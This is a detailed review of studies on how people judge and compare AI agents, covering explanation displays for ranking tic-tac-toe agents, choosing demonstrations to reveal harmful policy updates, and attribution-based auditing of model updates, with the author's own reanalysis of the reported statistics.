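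### Why the best agent depends on the opponent

To establish the true order, the researchers had every pair of agents play 1,000 games. Each agent therefore played 5,000. They also had each agent play 1,000 games against a player that chose its squares at random:

| Agent | Standard deviation of noise | Layer | Tournament wins out of 5,000 | Wins against the random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | none | none | 4,470 | 98.2% |
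| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

Agents 4, 5 and 6 received noise with the same standard deviation, but in different layers, and Agent 4 won four times as many games as Agent 6. An experimenter therefore can't produce an agent of a chosen quality just by setting the amount of noise, and instead has to make many mutants, measure them and pick the ones she needs. The gaps between consecutive agents range from 543 to 1,099 wins, although Dodge and colleagues describe the six as evenly spread, with about 700 fewer wins at each step.

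The total number of wins also doesn't show how close some pairs were. Agent 3 beat Agent 4 by only 526 games to 474. Two equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Agent 3 is clearly higher in the table because it did better against the others. For example, it beat Agent 2 in 332 games, while Agent 4 beat Agent 2 in only 60.

Agents 4 and 5 are harder to rank. Agent 4 beat Agent 5 by 592 games to 408 and won more games overall, but Agent 5 did better against the random player and against Agent 6, the weakest in the tournament. The totals imply that Agent 5 beat Agent 6 in 909 games, compared with 858 for Agent 4 and 778 for Agent 3. Someone who wanted an agent to beat weak opponents would have good reason to prefer Agent 5. The researchers asked participants to rank the agents from "best" to "worst", but that wording does not specify which opponents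 count.

### Two hours of games and questions

The ten participants, aged 20 to 68, answered flyers posted around the community. Their backgrounds included art, English, finance, computer science and engineering. Each came to the lab alone, learned the game and the displays from a tutorial, and had up to two hours to rank the agents while thinking aloud. The researchers named each agent after a randomly assigned colour.

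Participants chose which two agents would play and stepped through the game with one of the three displays on screen. After each game, they wrote down what had happened, what they found good, bad or interesting, whether the display had helped them understand the agent's reasons, and what the agent should do differently. They rated both agents' expertise from 1 to 5, then decided whether to watch another game or try ranking the agents.

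These questions come from the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the mid-1970s. After a training exercise, a leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how they could do better. Fire crews and medical teams have adopted the method too. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found the method had a moderate benefit overall.

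Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the review for one person judging an AI agent. Eleven students watched an agent play a game built in StarCraft II and stopped after every third decision. Each time, they described what had happened and why, studied the agent's explanation, said whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and predicted what would happen next. Participants in this study and a follow-up said the process helped them organise their thoughts, but neither study compared them with people who worked without it.

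Khanna, Dodge and colleagues made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Everyone saw the same explanations and looked for ten bugs in an agent, but only some people followed the review process. The figures appear in Dodge's dissertation:

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the bugs found) | 23% | 8% |
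| Precision (share of reports that were right) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were significant. People who write twice as many reports tend to find more bugs, but the higher precision suggests that the extra reports were not just guesses. Even so, people with the review missed most of the bugs, and more than four-fifths of their reports were wrong.

For the ranking study, Dodge and colleagues applied the review to whole games instead of single decisions. They left out the question of what was supposed to happen, because the agent was always supposed to win. All ten participants followed the process, so the study can't show how much the process helped them rank the agents, though it did give them notes to look back at.

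### Scoring a ranking

Dodge and colleagues scored each ranking in two ways. The ranking loss adds up how far each agent is from its true place:

loss = Σ |rank given by the participant − true rank|

The other score, which they call the pigeonhole score, is the number of agents in exactly the right place. For example, the participant known as P05 put the agents in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6:

| Agent | True rank | P05's rank | Distance |
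|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The loss is 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6, and two agents are ranked correctly.

The paper's results table lists P05's total loss as 4, which appears to be a mistake. The table marks each error with arrows, one for each place, and there are 40 arrows, but the printed losses add up to only 38. The paper also gives an average loss of 3.5 for P03, P04, P05 and P07 as a group. The other three had losses of 4, 0 and 4, so P05's must be 4 × 3.5 − 8 = 6. With this correction, the ten participants had an average loss of exactly 4.

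Random guessing would give an average loss of about 11.7, compared with the 4 here. That average is the sum of the six agents' average distances from their correct places. For example, a guesser is equally likely to put Agent 1 in any of the six places, so its average distance from first place is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 6 = 2.5. For n agents, the average loss is (n² − 1) / 3. The worst possible loss for six agents is 18, for a completely reversed ranking.

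The participants did much better than random guessing. Seven of the ten had a loss of 4 or less, and two of them, P04 and P09, ranked all six agents correctly. Only 24 of the 720 possible orders have a loss that low, so a guesser would achieve it about 3 per cent of the time.

### Which agents people confused

The best and worst agents were the easiest to place. Seven people placed Agent 1 correctly and seven placed Agent 6 correctly, but only three did so for Agent 3 and three for Agent 4. Dodge and colleagues take this as a sign that people need better explanations to tell the middle agents apart. Part of the pattern would appear however good the explanations were, because a middle agent can be confused with neighbours on both sides instead of just one.

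Looking at pairs of neighbours avoids this problem. The arrows in the paper's table are enough to reconstruct every participant's order, and from those orders one can count how many people put each pair the right way round:

| Pair | Games won by the better agent, out of 1,000 | People who ordered the pair correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 726 | 7 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 668 | 8 |
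| Agents 3 and 4 | 526 | 7 |
| Agents 4 and 5 | 592 | 5 |
| Agents 5 and 6 | 909 | 9 |

Agents 3 and 4 were the most evenly matched, but seven of the ten participants ordered them correctly. Participants had the most trouble with Agents 4 and 5, which half of them ordered incorrectly. This is the pair whose order depends on the opponent, so someone who had mostly seen the two play weak agents could have ranked Agent 5 higher without misunderstanding what they saw. With only ten participants, however, the difference between five and seven correct answers could easily be luck.

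The expertise ratings that people gave after each game followed the true order more closely, when averaged over all ten participants, than their final rankings seemed to. Dodge and colleagues therefore wonder whether it might be better to build a ranking from ratings made along the way. But averaging removes many individual mistakes, so the fair comparison is with the average of the final rankings:

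| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final rank | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

These averages also put the agents in the true order, except that Agents 4 and 5 tie. The apparent advantage of the ratings may therefore come mostly from averaging.

### How people spent their time

Participants favoured different displays. Two kept Scores Through-Time open for more than 90 per cent of the session, and one of them compared it to charts in sports coverage. Another spent 85 per cent of the time with Scores Best-to-Worst. Half the participants stayed with one display for at least ten minutes, then switched to another for a long stretch. Scores On-the-Board was nobody's most-used display, but four people made it their second choice. Of the two people with perfect rankings, P04 used Scores Through-Time almost exclusively, while P09 made substantial use of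 all three displays.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that a study which gives each person a single display may miss the benefit of using several together.

Participants also had to decide which agents to watch. There were fifteen pairs, and the result of a game could depend on which agent moved first, so nobody had time to cover everything thoroughly. The researchers describe four approaches:

- P06 was the person who switched between agents 357 times to keep all the games at the same stage. This helped P06 to drop an early theory that a steep curve in Scores Best-to-Worst was the sign of a good agent.
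- P01, P03 and P05 spread their attention fairly evenly over the agents.
- P04 and P10 looked for the best agent first, tested it against several opponents, and then looked for the next best.
- P08 and P09 made their own charts of results.

None of these approaches guaranteed a good ranking. Looking for the best agent first led to both a perfect ranking and the worst one, P10's, which had a loss of 8. P09 charted each agent's opponents and results, could see from the charts which pairs were still missing, and ranked the agents perfectly. P08 wrote down only the winners and later assumed that Agent 6 had no wins because it had hardly played, though it had been in three of the seven games P08 had watched.

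#### Many short viewings or a few long ones

The number of games people watched seemed to matter more. Four participants typically watched 13 games at about three minutes each, and their average loss was 2. Five watched fewer games and spent longer on each, and their average loss was 5.6. The tenth participant watched few games and did not spend long on them.

One likely reason is that a single result can be misleading. In the tournament, the worse agent won 16 per cent of all games. The worse agent won about eight of the 34 games P04 watched. In one of them, Agent 1 lost to Agent 6, which happened in only 25 of their 1,000 tournament games. But P04 also saw Agent 1 beat Agent 6 four times, and ranked both correctly.

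P10 saw Agent 1 only once, in a game it lost to Agent 3. P10 ranked Agent 1 third according to the paper's text, but fourth according to the arrows in the table, which give the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 6, 5. If P10 had put Agent 1 first and left the others in the same order, the ranking's loss would have been 2 instead of 8. P10 seemed aware of the risk of judging Agent 1 on one game, and wished for one more.

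The difference between the groups is not conclusive. The four people who watched many games had losses of 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the five who watched fewer had losses of 4, 4, 6, 6 and 8. Randomly dividing these nine losses into groups of four and five would produce a difference in averages this large about 8 per cent of the time. Participants also chose how to watch, so those who watched many games may simply have understood the game faster.

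The people who watched fewer games said more about the displays. P02 noticed an agent passing up a winning move, and P10 noticed one that had not given its winning move a score of 100 per cent. The four who watched many games ranked the agents best but left the least evidence of having used the explanations. They often wrote "Nothing" when asked what in the display had helped them, although they had moved the cursor over it and seemed to be looking at it. Only one of them wrote anything the researchers could count as an interpretation of a display.

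### Whether the loss measures the explanation

In microscopy, resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can see two points as separate. Dodge and colleagues similarly define explanation resolution as the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people detect. People may need no explanation to tell a beginner from an expert, but a high-resolution one to tell two experts apart. The researchers propose measuring resolution by the average ranking loss of people who use the explanation, so a lower loss means a higher resolution.

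They illustrate the calculation by grouping their participants according to the displays each person used most:

| Displays | Participants | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Through-Time | P03, P04, P05, P07 | 3.5 |
| Best-to-Worst | P06 | 4 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | P02 | 4 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | P01 | 6 |
| All three | P08, P09, P10 | 4 |

By this measure, Scores Through-Time has the highest resolution. Dodge and colleagues stress that the calculation is only a demonstration, and three of the five groups consist of one person. Participants also chose their own displays, so a good result might be due to the people who chose a display rather than the display itself.

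Ranking loss depends on how far apart the agents are as well as on the explanation, and a larger sample would not change that. The same people with the same displays would have a loss near 0 for six very different agents and near 11.7 for six almost identical ones. Losses are therefore comparable only when everyone ranks the same agents under the same conditions. A measure closer to a microscope's resolution would be the smallest gap between two agents that people can reliably detect. For example, people might reliably order two agents if one wins at least 70 per cent of their games against each other. Finding that gap would require testing many pairs, some close and some far apart.

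#### Watching who wins

Everyone in the study had explanations, so the study did not measure how well people would have done without them. This matters because the board showed who won every game, so a participant could have ignored the explanations and ranked the agents by counting wins.

The tournament gives a rough estimate of how well she would do that way. Suppose ten people each watched one game between every pair of neighbours in the ranking and assumed that the winner was better. On average, they would order 7.3 + 6.7 + 5.3 + 5.9 + 9.1 = 34.3 of the 50 pairs correctly. The actual participants ordered 36 correctly, so results alone could easily explain how well they did. This does not prove that they relied on results, since they watched different sets of games and had other evidence.

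Some evidence suggests that the displays influenced the rankings. P09 put Agent 3 above Agent 4 because Agent 3's decisions made sense in the graphs, and a single result was least informative for this pair. Comments like this show that a person used an explanation to reach a judgement, but not that the judgement would have been worse without it.

A control group that saw only the board would have tested this directly. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, from the same research group, had used one in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, an experiment with 124 people that compared two kinds of explanation, separately and together, with no explanation. Another option would be to stop each game before the end, so that participants had to judge the agents by their decisions.

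Dodge and colleagues reply that their study was qualitative. They wanted to see what people would do when left to choose their own displays and games, and small studies like this are good at revealing unexpected behaviour. They acknowledge that the results are hard to generalise because the sample was small, the study used a single game, and they didn't control what each person saw. This is a fair defence of the observations about how people worked, but it doesn't support using the losses to measure the displays.

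#### Random damage and real faults

The researchers also acknowledge that mutants may not resemble the agents people meet in practice. Noise damages a network at random, whereas faults from training are often systematic. For example, an agent that learns from random games may consistently underestimate threats, and changing its training might produce one version that blocks and another that doesn't. An explanation could reveal that pattern, but a randomly damaged network may not have one. The displays might therefore be more useful for real agents than for mutants, or they might only seem useful with mutants because badly damaged ones make such obvious mistakes.

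Dodge and colleagues suggest repeating the test with agents saved at different stages of training, as Du and colleagues later did with their robots. Dodge's dissertation includes data on such agents, on agents trained too narrowly against particular opponents, and on agents with faults in how they perceive the board or act on it.

#### Why ask people at all

A computer can rank the agents by playing thousands of these games. Dodge and colleagues left the resulting statistics out of the tool because they would have revealed the ranking. They chose a game whose statistics are easy to compute so that they could check people's rankings, but they intend the explanations for systems that have no such statistics yet. They compare people judging such systems to a coach who has to pick a team after a few practice sessions, before the season has any results. If the comparison holds, a useful explanation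 should help most when people have seen few games, but in this study the people who saw few games did worst.

### A larger study with a control group

Dodge's dissertation reports a later experiment that did include people without explanations. In the lab, 87 participants ranked four agents with one of eight combinations of the three displays, from none to all three. The software could now show several displays at once, and it gave everyone the same amount of time per game. Participants also rated how much they liked their combination, from 1 to 7:

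| Displays | Average loss | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 3.60 | 5.20 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 3.80 | 4.44 |
| None | 3.82 | 2.91 |
| Through-Time | 4.36 | 5.08 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 4.40 | 5.56 |
| All three | 4.55 | 4.82 |
| Best-to-Worst | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| On-the-Board | 4.73 | 3.91 |

A loss of about 4 is much worse here than in the first study. With four agents, random guessing gives an average loss of (16 − 1) / 3 = 5, and the maximum is 8. The eight groups averaged about 4.2, only slightly better than guessing. Dodge notes that the agents were close in quality, which made the task difficult.

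Dodge notes that the two best groups each had two displays, and suggests that the combination helped people answer different questions. Scores On-the-Board did worst on its own but was part of both of the best pairs. Dodge concludes that finding the single best explanation is probably the wrong goal.

The results only weakly support that conclusion. The remaining pair, Through-Time and Best-to-Worst, did worse than the control group, which had no displays, and the best pair beat that group by only 0.22. Dodge reports no significance tests, and each group had only about eleven people. If eight groups of that size had all been guessing, the gap between the best and worst averages would typically have been about 1.8 points. The actual gap was 1.13, so these differences give no good reason to think that any combination was better than another.

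In the experiment, people who saw only the board ranked the agents better than five of the seven groups with displays, and were the least satisfied with what they had been given. This makes it harder to credit the displays for the good rankings in the first study. It doesn't prove that the displays are useless, because a moderate benefit could go undetected in groups this small.

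## Comparing an agent with its own updated version

Researchers made the mutants in the ranking studies by deliberately damaging copies of an agent. An ordinary update also produces two versions of one agent, but the user doesn't know which is better. Suppose she corrects a robot vacuum cleaner because it keeps catching on a rug. The new version may avoid only the rug, or it may avoid half the room as well. She has to decide whether to keep the new version or go back to the old one.

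### What people expect from an update

Many people expect an update to help before they have seen any evidence. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a program had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball", five of them wrongly. Some participants corrected the program's labels, some told it which words to look for, and some gave it no feedback. All then estimated how well it would sort another set of emails.

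Of the people who had suggested words, 76 per cent expected the program to improve, compared with 59 per cent of those who had corrected labels and 47 per cent of those who had given no feedback. Just over half of the no-feedback group thought the program would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. One of them wrote that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it". Participants predicted only four times that the program would now mislabel an email it had labelled correctly.

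This optimism was reasonable for the people who gave feedback. When the researchers later applied that feedback, the program's accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points from 76.5 per cent. Expecting improvement from a program that had received nothing to learn from was a clearer mistake.

People who watch a system over several rounds can also become too pessimistic. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people to check a program that marked faces in photographs. The program was right 80 per cent of the time in all three rounds, but participants estimated its accuracy as lower in the third round than in the first. Telling some of them that it was learning from their feedback between rounds made no significant difference. People who had to redraw the program's boxes were more inclined to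 think it had got worse than people who only marked each answer right or wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave detailed feedback underestimated the program even when it did improve.

Honeycutt and colleagues got the opposite result with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Its accuracy was also constant, but participants thought it was improving. The researchers propose that people remember an obvious error better after correcting it, whereas choosing the most relevant words in a passage is partly a matter of opinion and feels like bringing the program closer to their own view. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible reason.

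Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people for a forecast, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues asked about performance that people had already seen. The evidence that people assume improvement is therefore strongest for those who have not yet watched the new version.

### Correcting an agent on a grid

*Assessing Policy Updates* reports a 2025 experiment by Matan Solomon, Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat on what to show people after an update. Their agent moves around a grid with coloured balls, tiles of lava and a goal. It can go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball, and the game ends when it reaches the goal or after 70 steps. Its score is

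score = 4 × blue balls + 2 × green balls − 2 × red balls − 3 × lava tiles entered − 0.1 × steps

Participants knew these weights, so everyone had the same standard for a good agent.

The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights. Some avoided lava much more strongly than others, and they valued the balls differently. An "update" replaced the agent's current policy with another one from this bank. Each participant took a tutorial and a quiz, played three practice games, and then went through five rounds:

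1. She watched the agent play on one board.
2. She went back through the game and, wherever she disagreed with the agent's action, gave the one she preferred.
3. The program looked at policies near the current one in the bank and picked the one that agreed with the most corrections.
4. She saw a demonstration of the old and new policies side by side.
5. She kept one of them.

The program measured agreement by counting the corrected states in which a policy's preferred action matched the participant's. If the participant made five corrections, the program picked a policy that matched four of them over one that matched three.

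This rule can easily choose a worse agent. It counts only the moves that the participant corrected, so it can choose a policy that matches four corrections but spoils twenty moves that were fine. It also gives all corrections equal weight, so a policy that removes two wasted steps, worth 0.2 points, beats one that avoids a single lava tile, worth 3 points.

When participants had to accept every update, 74 per cent of updates raised the agent's score on the board where the participant had corrected it, and 65 per cent raised its average score over a fixed set of 18 boards. The researchers warned participants before each comparison that an update could make the agent worse.

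### Choosing which board to show

The experiment randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in what they saw after each update:

- **Control:** a written notice that the agent had changed. This group saw no demonstration and could not reject the update.
- **Same board:** both policies on the board where the participant had given her corrections.
- **Random board:** both policies on a board drawn at random from the 18.
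- **Salient contrast:** both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Both DISAGREEMENTS and the salient-contrast method look for the most important difference. DISAGREEMENTS ranks moments by the agents' own Q-values, while the salient-contrast method ranks whole boards by the score the participant has been told to care about.

Here is an invented choice between three boards. The old policy keeps well away from lava, and the new one cares less about it:

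| Board | Old policy | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blue ball next to lava | 2 − 2.0 = 0.0 | 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 | +3.6 |
| B: blue ball behind lava | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 6 − 9 − 2.0 = −5.0 | −5.2 |
| C: no lava | 6 − 3.0 = 3.0 | 6 − 2.6 = 3.4 | +0.4 |

On board A, the old policy takes only the green ball and reaches the goal in 20 steps. The new policy also takes the blue ball and reaches the goal in 24 steps. On board B, the new policy again takes both balls but enters three lava tiles. Over the three boards, the old policy averages 1.07 and the new one 0.67, so the participant should reject the update.

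Suppose she gave her corrections on board A, perhaps because the agent kept passing the blue ball. A demonstration on the same board would show her a clear success. A demonstration on a random board would have a two-in-three chance of favouring the new policy. The salient-contrast method would pick board B, since 5.2 is the largest difference in either direction, and she would see the agent walk through lava.

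### Which updates people accepted

The researchers recruited 308 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed data from the 280 who gave relevant corrections and passed an attention check. They scored each choice between the old and new policies on whether the chosen policy was better on average across the 18 boards, and separately on whether it was better on the board where the participant had given corrections.

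Over the 18 boards, the salient-contrast group chose correctly more often than each of the other three. The comparison with the control group says little about judgement, because that group had no choice to make. Its score is simply the share of updates that helped. The largest gap between the salient-contrast and same-board groups was for harmful updates:

| Correct choices | Same board | Salient contrast | p-value |
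|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| Helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |

When an update helped over the 18 boards, the salient-contrast group had only a slight advantage. The two groups did not reliably differ when an update was harmful on the corrected board. "Harmful" includes any update that failed to improve the score.

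The percentages in the first row and the test statistic that Solomon and colleagues report for it are consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 in the salient-contrast group and 29 out of 69 in the same-board group, or about one harmful update per participant. The researchers treated choices by the same person as independent, which they are not. This makes some of their p-values too small, but it probably matters little for the harmful updates because most people can have contributed only one or two.

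The same-board group's advantage in the second row comes partly from the scoring. Participants made one choice per update and did not judge the corrected board separately. In the example above, the two measures have opposite correct answers, so a participant who sees board B and rejects the update is right across all the boards but wrong on board A.

#### Assuming improvement or believing the demonstration

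Solomon and colleagues conclude that people in the other groups often assumed an update had helped, and that salient contrasts counteracted this bias. The same-board group accepted 58 per cent of harmful updates, but this may have been because the demonstrations were misleading.

The control group's figures suggest how often this could happen. If 74 per cent of updates helped on the corrected board and only 65 per cent helped overall, then at least 9 per cent helped on that board but not overall. An unbiased participant who trusted what she saw would have accepted these 9 per cent, which make up at least a quarter of the 35 per cent that didn't help overall.

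The same-board group's result is also compatible with guessing, since someone who tossed a coin for each of 69 updates would get 29 or fewer right about 11 per cent of the time. Measuring the bias itself would have required a group that received only the written notice and could still reject the update. The experiment is still good evidence that the choice of board affects whether people notice a harmful update, whatever they assumed beforehand.

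#### The final agents

After five rounds, the salient-contrast group's agents averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards. This was significantly higher than the random-board group's 9.02 and the control group's 8.11, but the researchers don't claim a significant advantage over the same-board group. The 1.66-point gap between the salient-contrast and control groups is worth a little less than one green ball per game. Some of the gap may come simply from being allowed to reject updates.

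Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02) but only marginal compared with the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078). These tests were one-tailed, and only the first result would be significant with two-tailed tests.

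Handing over more often is not necessarily a better decision, because a participant who plays better than her agent loses money by letting it play. On a scale where 4 meant the agent was as good as the participant, participants rated their agents 3.64 on average in the salient-contrast group, 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the control group. Within the salient-contrast group, however, people who handed over had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. Salient contrasts may therefore have helped people recognise when their agent was good, although even a good agent could have been worse than the person who trained it.

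Average satisfaction was 4.98 out of 7 for the same board, 4.90 for the salient contrast and 4.61 for the random board, and the differences were not significant. The same-board group agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. Solomon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing both the corrected board and a salient contrast, since the first connects the update with the user's corrections and the second can reveal a problem elsewhere.

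### When the program doesn't know the right score

The program can find the board with the largest difference in score only if it has the weights the user would use to score each game. The experiment met this condition by giving everyone the same weights. With those weights, the program can also calculate each policy's average over all the boards and report which is higher, so the user hardly needs to watch a demonstration. But users give corrections mainly because the program does not have an exact description of what they want.

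If the program's weights are wrong, it may show the wrong board. Suppose the user in the example minds lava less and would take off only 1 point per tile. On board B, the new policy would then score 6 − 3 − 2.0 = 1.0, which is 0.8 more than the old one. The update would help on all three boards, and the largest difference would be the 3.6 points on board A. A program that still took off 3 points per tile would show her board B, where the difference is much smaller by her own weights. She might still judge the update correctly, because she can see the balls and the lava, but she would no longer be shown the most informative board.

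Even with the right weights, the largest difference may not be typical. Suppose an update gains 0.5 points on each of 17 boards and loses 5.2 on the eighteenth. The net gain is 8.5 − 5.2 = 3.3 points, or about 0.18 per board. The salient-contrast method would show the one board where the new policy does worse, and a participant who judged by that board would reject a slightly better agent. Showing the average difference next to the demonstration would help prevent this mistake, but calculating that average requires the same weights.

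A program could instead look for boards where the two policies behave most differently, as Du and colleagues did with robots. This requires no knowledge of the user's preferences, but it may pick a board where the policies take two equally good routes around the lava. Alternatively, the program could estimate the weights from the user's corrections. But the estimate would be least reliable for situations she has not corrected, such as lava that never appeared on her board, and she most needs a warning about those.

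The bank of policies also made the task easier than it would be with many real updates. Each policy was fully trained and had a consistent preference, such as a weaker aversion to lava, so a viewer could recognise it in one game and expect to see it again. An agent that learns directly from a few corrections might change only slightly, or it might fail in a few odd positions and play normally elsewhere. A user would learn much less about such an agent from one demonstration. The researchers had also selected the 18 boards to bring out different behaviour, whereas a household robot's user has no list of situations that covers everything the robot might do.

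Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the simple grid and pre-trained policies limit how far their results apply to real systems, and that their method for choosing a board may not work in other environments. They also measured participants' willingness to rely on the agent only once, at the end.

### Comparing what two versions rely on

A developer can also compare the information that two versions use. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) does this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It uses feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output.

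They calculate the attributions by occlusion. The program replaces one feature with its average value in the training data and measures how far the classifier's score for a category falls. After doing this for both versions, it subtracts the old attribution φ_A from the new one φ_B:

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

Here x is one input, such as the measurements of one tumour. Suppose a classifier judges from a tumour's size and texture whether it is malignant:

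| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "malignant" | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Fall in score with average size | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Fall in score with average texture | 0.4 | 1.7 | +1.3 |

Both versions classify the tumour as malignant, but the old one relied mostly on its size and the new one relies mostly on its texture. A doctor who knew that texture was an unreliable sign would want to know about the change even if the two versions were equally accurate.

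Hemmat and Fatemi then check how well the changes in attribution match the change in output:

- **Delta conservation error** is the average gap between the sum of the attribution changes and the change in score. In the example it is |(−0.7 + 1.3) − 0.6| = 0.
- **Behaviour-attribution coupling** is the correlation, over many inputs, between the total size of the attribution changes and the size of the change in score.
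- **Rank overlap** compares the ten most important features of each version. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** measures how differently the two versions spread their reliance over the features, with 0 meaning no difference.

The experiment covered 45 updates: three changes to each of five kinds of classifier, on each of three small datasets of tumours, wines and handwritten digits. Five of the updates had no visible effect, with a rank overlap of 1 and a conservation error of 0. Three of these five switched to a different way of searching for the same nearest neighbours. Larger changes often altered attributions and outputs together. For example, the coupling was 0.998 when a support vector machine for tumours switched to a different kind of boundary between the categories.

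Attributions can have high coupling and still fail to account for the change in output. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, had the highest average coupling (0.81) and the highest average conservation error (29.6). Their attribution changes averaged 36.2 in total size, so the error was about four-fifths as large as the changes. Occlusion changes one feature at a time, so it can count a joint effect twice or miss it. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend checking with another attribution method when the error is high.

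Some of the other figures are less informative than they look. Hemmat and Fatemi report that ten features accounted for nearly all the change in several wine classifiers, but the wine data has only thirteen features. Any two lists of ten must also share at least seven features, so their rank overlap can't fall below 7/13, or about 0.54.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest rules of thumb for developers. An update is probably benign if the attributions barely change, the coupling is below 0.2, the rank overlap is above 0.9 and the conservation error is near zero. It is risky if the attributions change noticeably while the coupling is below 0.2, or if the divergence is above 0.15. Making the trees deeper in one tumour classifier produced a divergence of 0.357, which is risky by the second rule. This is a reason to inspect the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier got worse, since a good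 update may also make a classifier rely on different features. The study had no human participants, and the researchers leave adjusting the thresholds through human studies to future work.

#### What attributions miss when an agent acts

Delta-Audit compares two classifiers on the same fixed inputs, whereas an agent's actions affect which states it reaches. A developer using the method on the grid agent would have to decide whether to compare the policies in the states the old one reaches, those the new one reaches, or both. The old policy's games might include very few states in which the agent is surrounded by lava.

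She would also have to connect each difference with its consequences. An attribution might show that the new policy gives less weight to lava when it chooses to go forward. This would be a useful warning, and might apply to boards that no demonstration had covered, but it would not show whether the agent then collects a blue ball safely or loses 9 points on the way. Attributions can also change a lot while the agent's actions, and therefore its score, stay the same. And a tiny change in attribution can accompany a switch between two nearly tied actions, one of which leads to a much worse position several moves later.

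A developer could combine the two methods by using attributions to find what the new policy has started to ignore, then running both policies on boards where that matters. In the example, if the attributions showed that lava had less influence on the new policy, she would choose board B. She would not need to know how many points the user takes off for lava, but she would need features that people can understand, such as the distance to the nearest lava tile.

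Neither method shows why the update caused the change. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that subtracting one explanation from another is only a first step. They discuss large language models, using the invented example of a medical chatbot that recommends urgent care in 90 per cent of emergencies before an update and in 20 per cent afterwards. Attributions might show that the new version gives more weight to words such as "mild" and less to "chest pain". Ciaperoni and colleagues would also compare the update with a placebo update, one that should not affect this behaviour, to see whether the same shift appears. They would then alter the suspected cause inside the model and check whether the recommendations change back.

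The updates in Delta-Audit that had no visible effect are somewhat like placebos, but the method doesn't alter anything inside the classifier to test a cause. In the grid experiment the cause is known, and a user would be unlikely to guess it from a demonstration. If her agent starts walking through lava after she tells it to pick up a blue ball, this is because the program has swapped in a policy that goes for the ball but already had a weak aversion to lava, not because her feedback taught the agent that lava is safe.

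## Describing strategies in the vocabulary of the game

Attributions help a developer only if people can understand the features, and players of most games already have words for what matters. Chess players, for example, talk about passed pawns and exposed kings whoever is playing. If a researcher describes every agent with the same set of concepts, anyone can compare the descriptions directly. Adding an agent requires only one more description, whereas a pairwise method requires comparing the new agent with every other agent.

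Here is an invented example with Centre, Corner and a third tic-tac-toe program:

| | Opens in the middle | Blocks when O threatens to win |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 100% | 100% |
| Corner | 0% | 100% |
| Third program | 50% | 60% |

The first column shows a difference in habit, and the second shows a difference in skill. Without the first column, Centre and Corner would look identical. This kind of comparison can reveal only the differences that its concepts cover, so the source of those concepts matters.

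### Concepts that people wrote: Ludii

Ludii is a system from Maastricht University that can run a wide range of board games. It builds each game from "ludemes", units of game-related information such as rolling dice or hopping over a piece. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) added a layer of concepts to Ludii. It defines a concept as an abstract representation that different games, moves or states can share, and names each one as players or designers would. Ludii had 428 concepts at the time.

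A concept is either binary, such as whether a game involves chance, or numerical, such as the number of players. Ludii reads many concepts directly from the rules, but it has to play the game to determine others. Each move consists of small actions, and Ludii records which concepts, such as capture, each action triggers. It then counts how often each concept occurs in a game and averages the counts over many games.

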